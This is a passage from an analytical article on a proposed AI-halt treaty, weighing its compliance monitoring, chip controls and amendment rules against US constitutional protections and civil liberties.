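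Restricting research is far more intrusive. Scher lists 28 methods for checking compliance, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations, but acknowledges that some may prove undesirable. Under the draft treaty, Chinese officials could interview American scientists about their work, though an American official might sit in.

In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching research would face a First Amendment challenge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a partial precedent by making nuclear weapons designs secret automatically, even in private laboratories. It is unclear whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide. A treaty would not settle the matter, because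 the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights. A ban on running certain experiments on large clusters would have a better chance of surviving in court than a ban on describing an algorithm, because it would limit what people do with machines.

Controls on chips raise different constitutional questions, about property and searches. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and owners whose chips it seized or shut down would demand compensation. Inspectors would need owners' consent, a warrant or a law that brings data centres under the looser rules for closely regulated industries. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1998, when it let international inspectors into American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

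The draft also gives voters little say after they have accepted it. The Executive Council can amend the treaty by consensus, so a president and the Chinese government could change limits that the Senate had approved. The suggested conditions for ending the halt include a record of success in making AI safe, but not a vote. The Senate could insist on approving every amendment, but this would slow responses to new methods.

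Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that an uncontrolled race is worse for liberty because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. The argument is strong if superintelligence is near and the treaty would stop it. If either assumption is wrong, citizens would live under surveillance without getting the protection.

An agreement would also have to restrict liberty more the longer it lasted. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, and to less than one after three, to give the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The treaty proposal describes this as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, and restricts research largely to avoid it. An agreement could concentrate on large data centres and leave most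 researchers alone if it were meant to last a year or two, but not if it were meant to last for decades.
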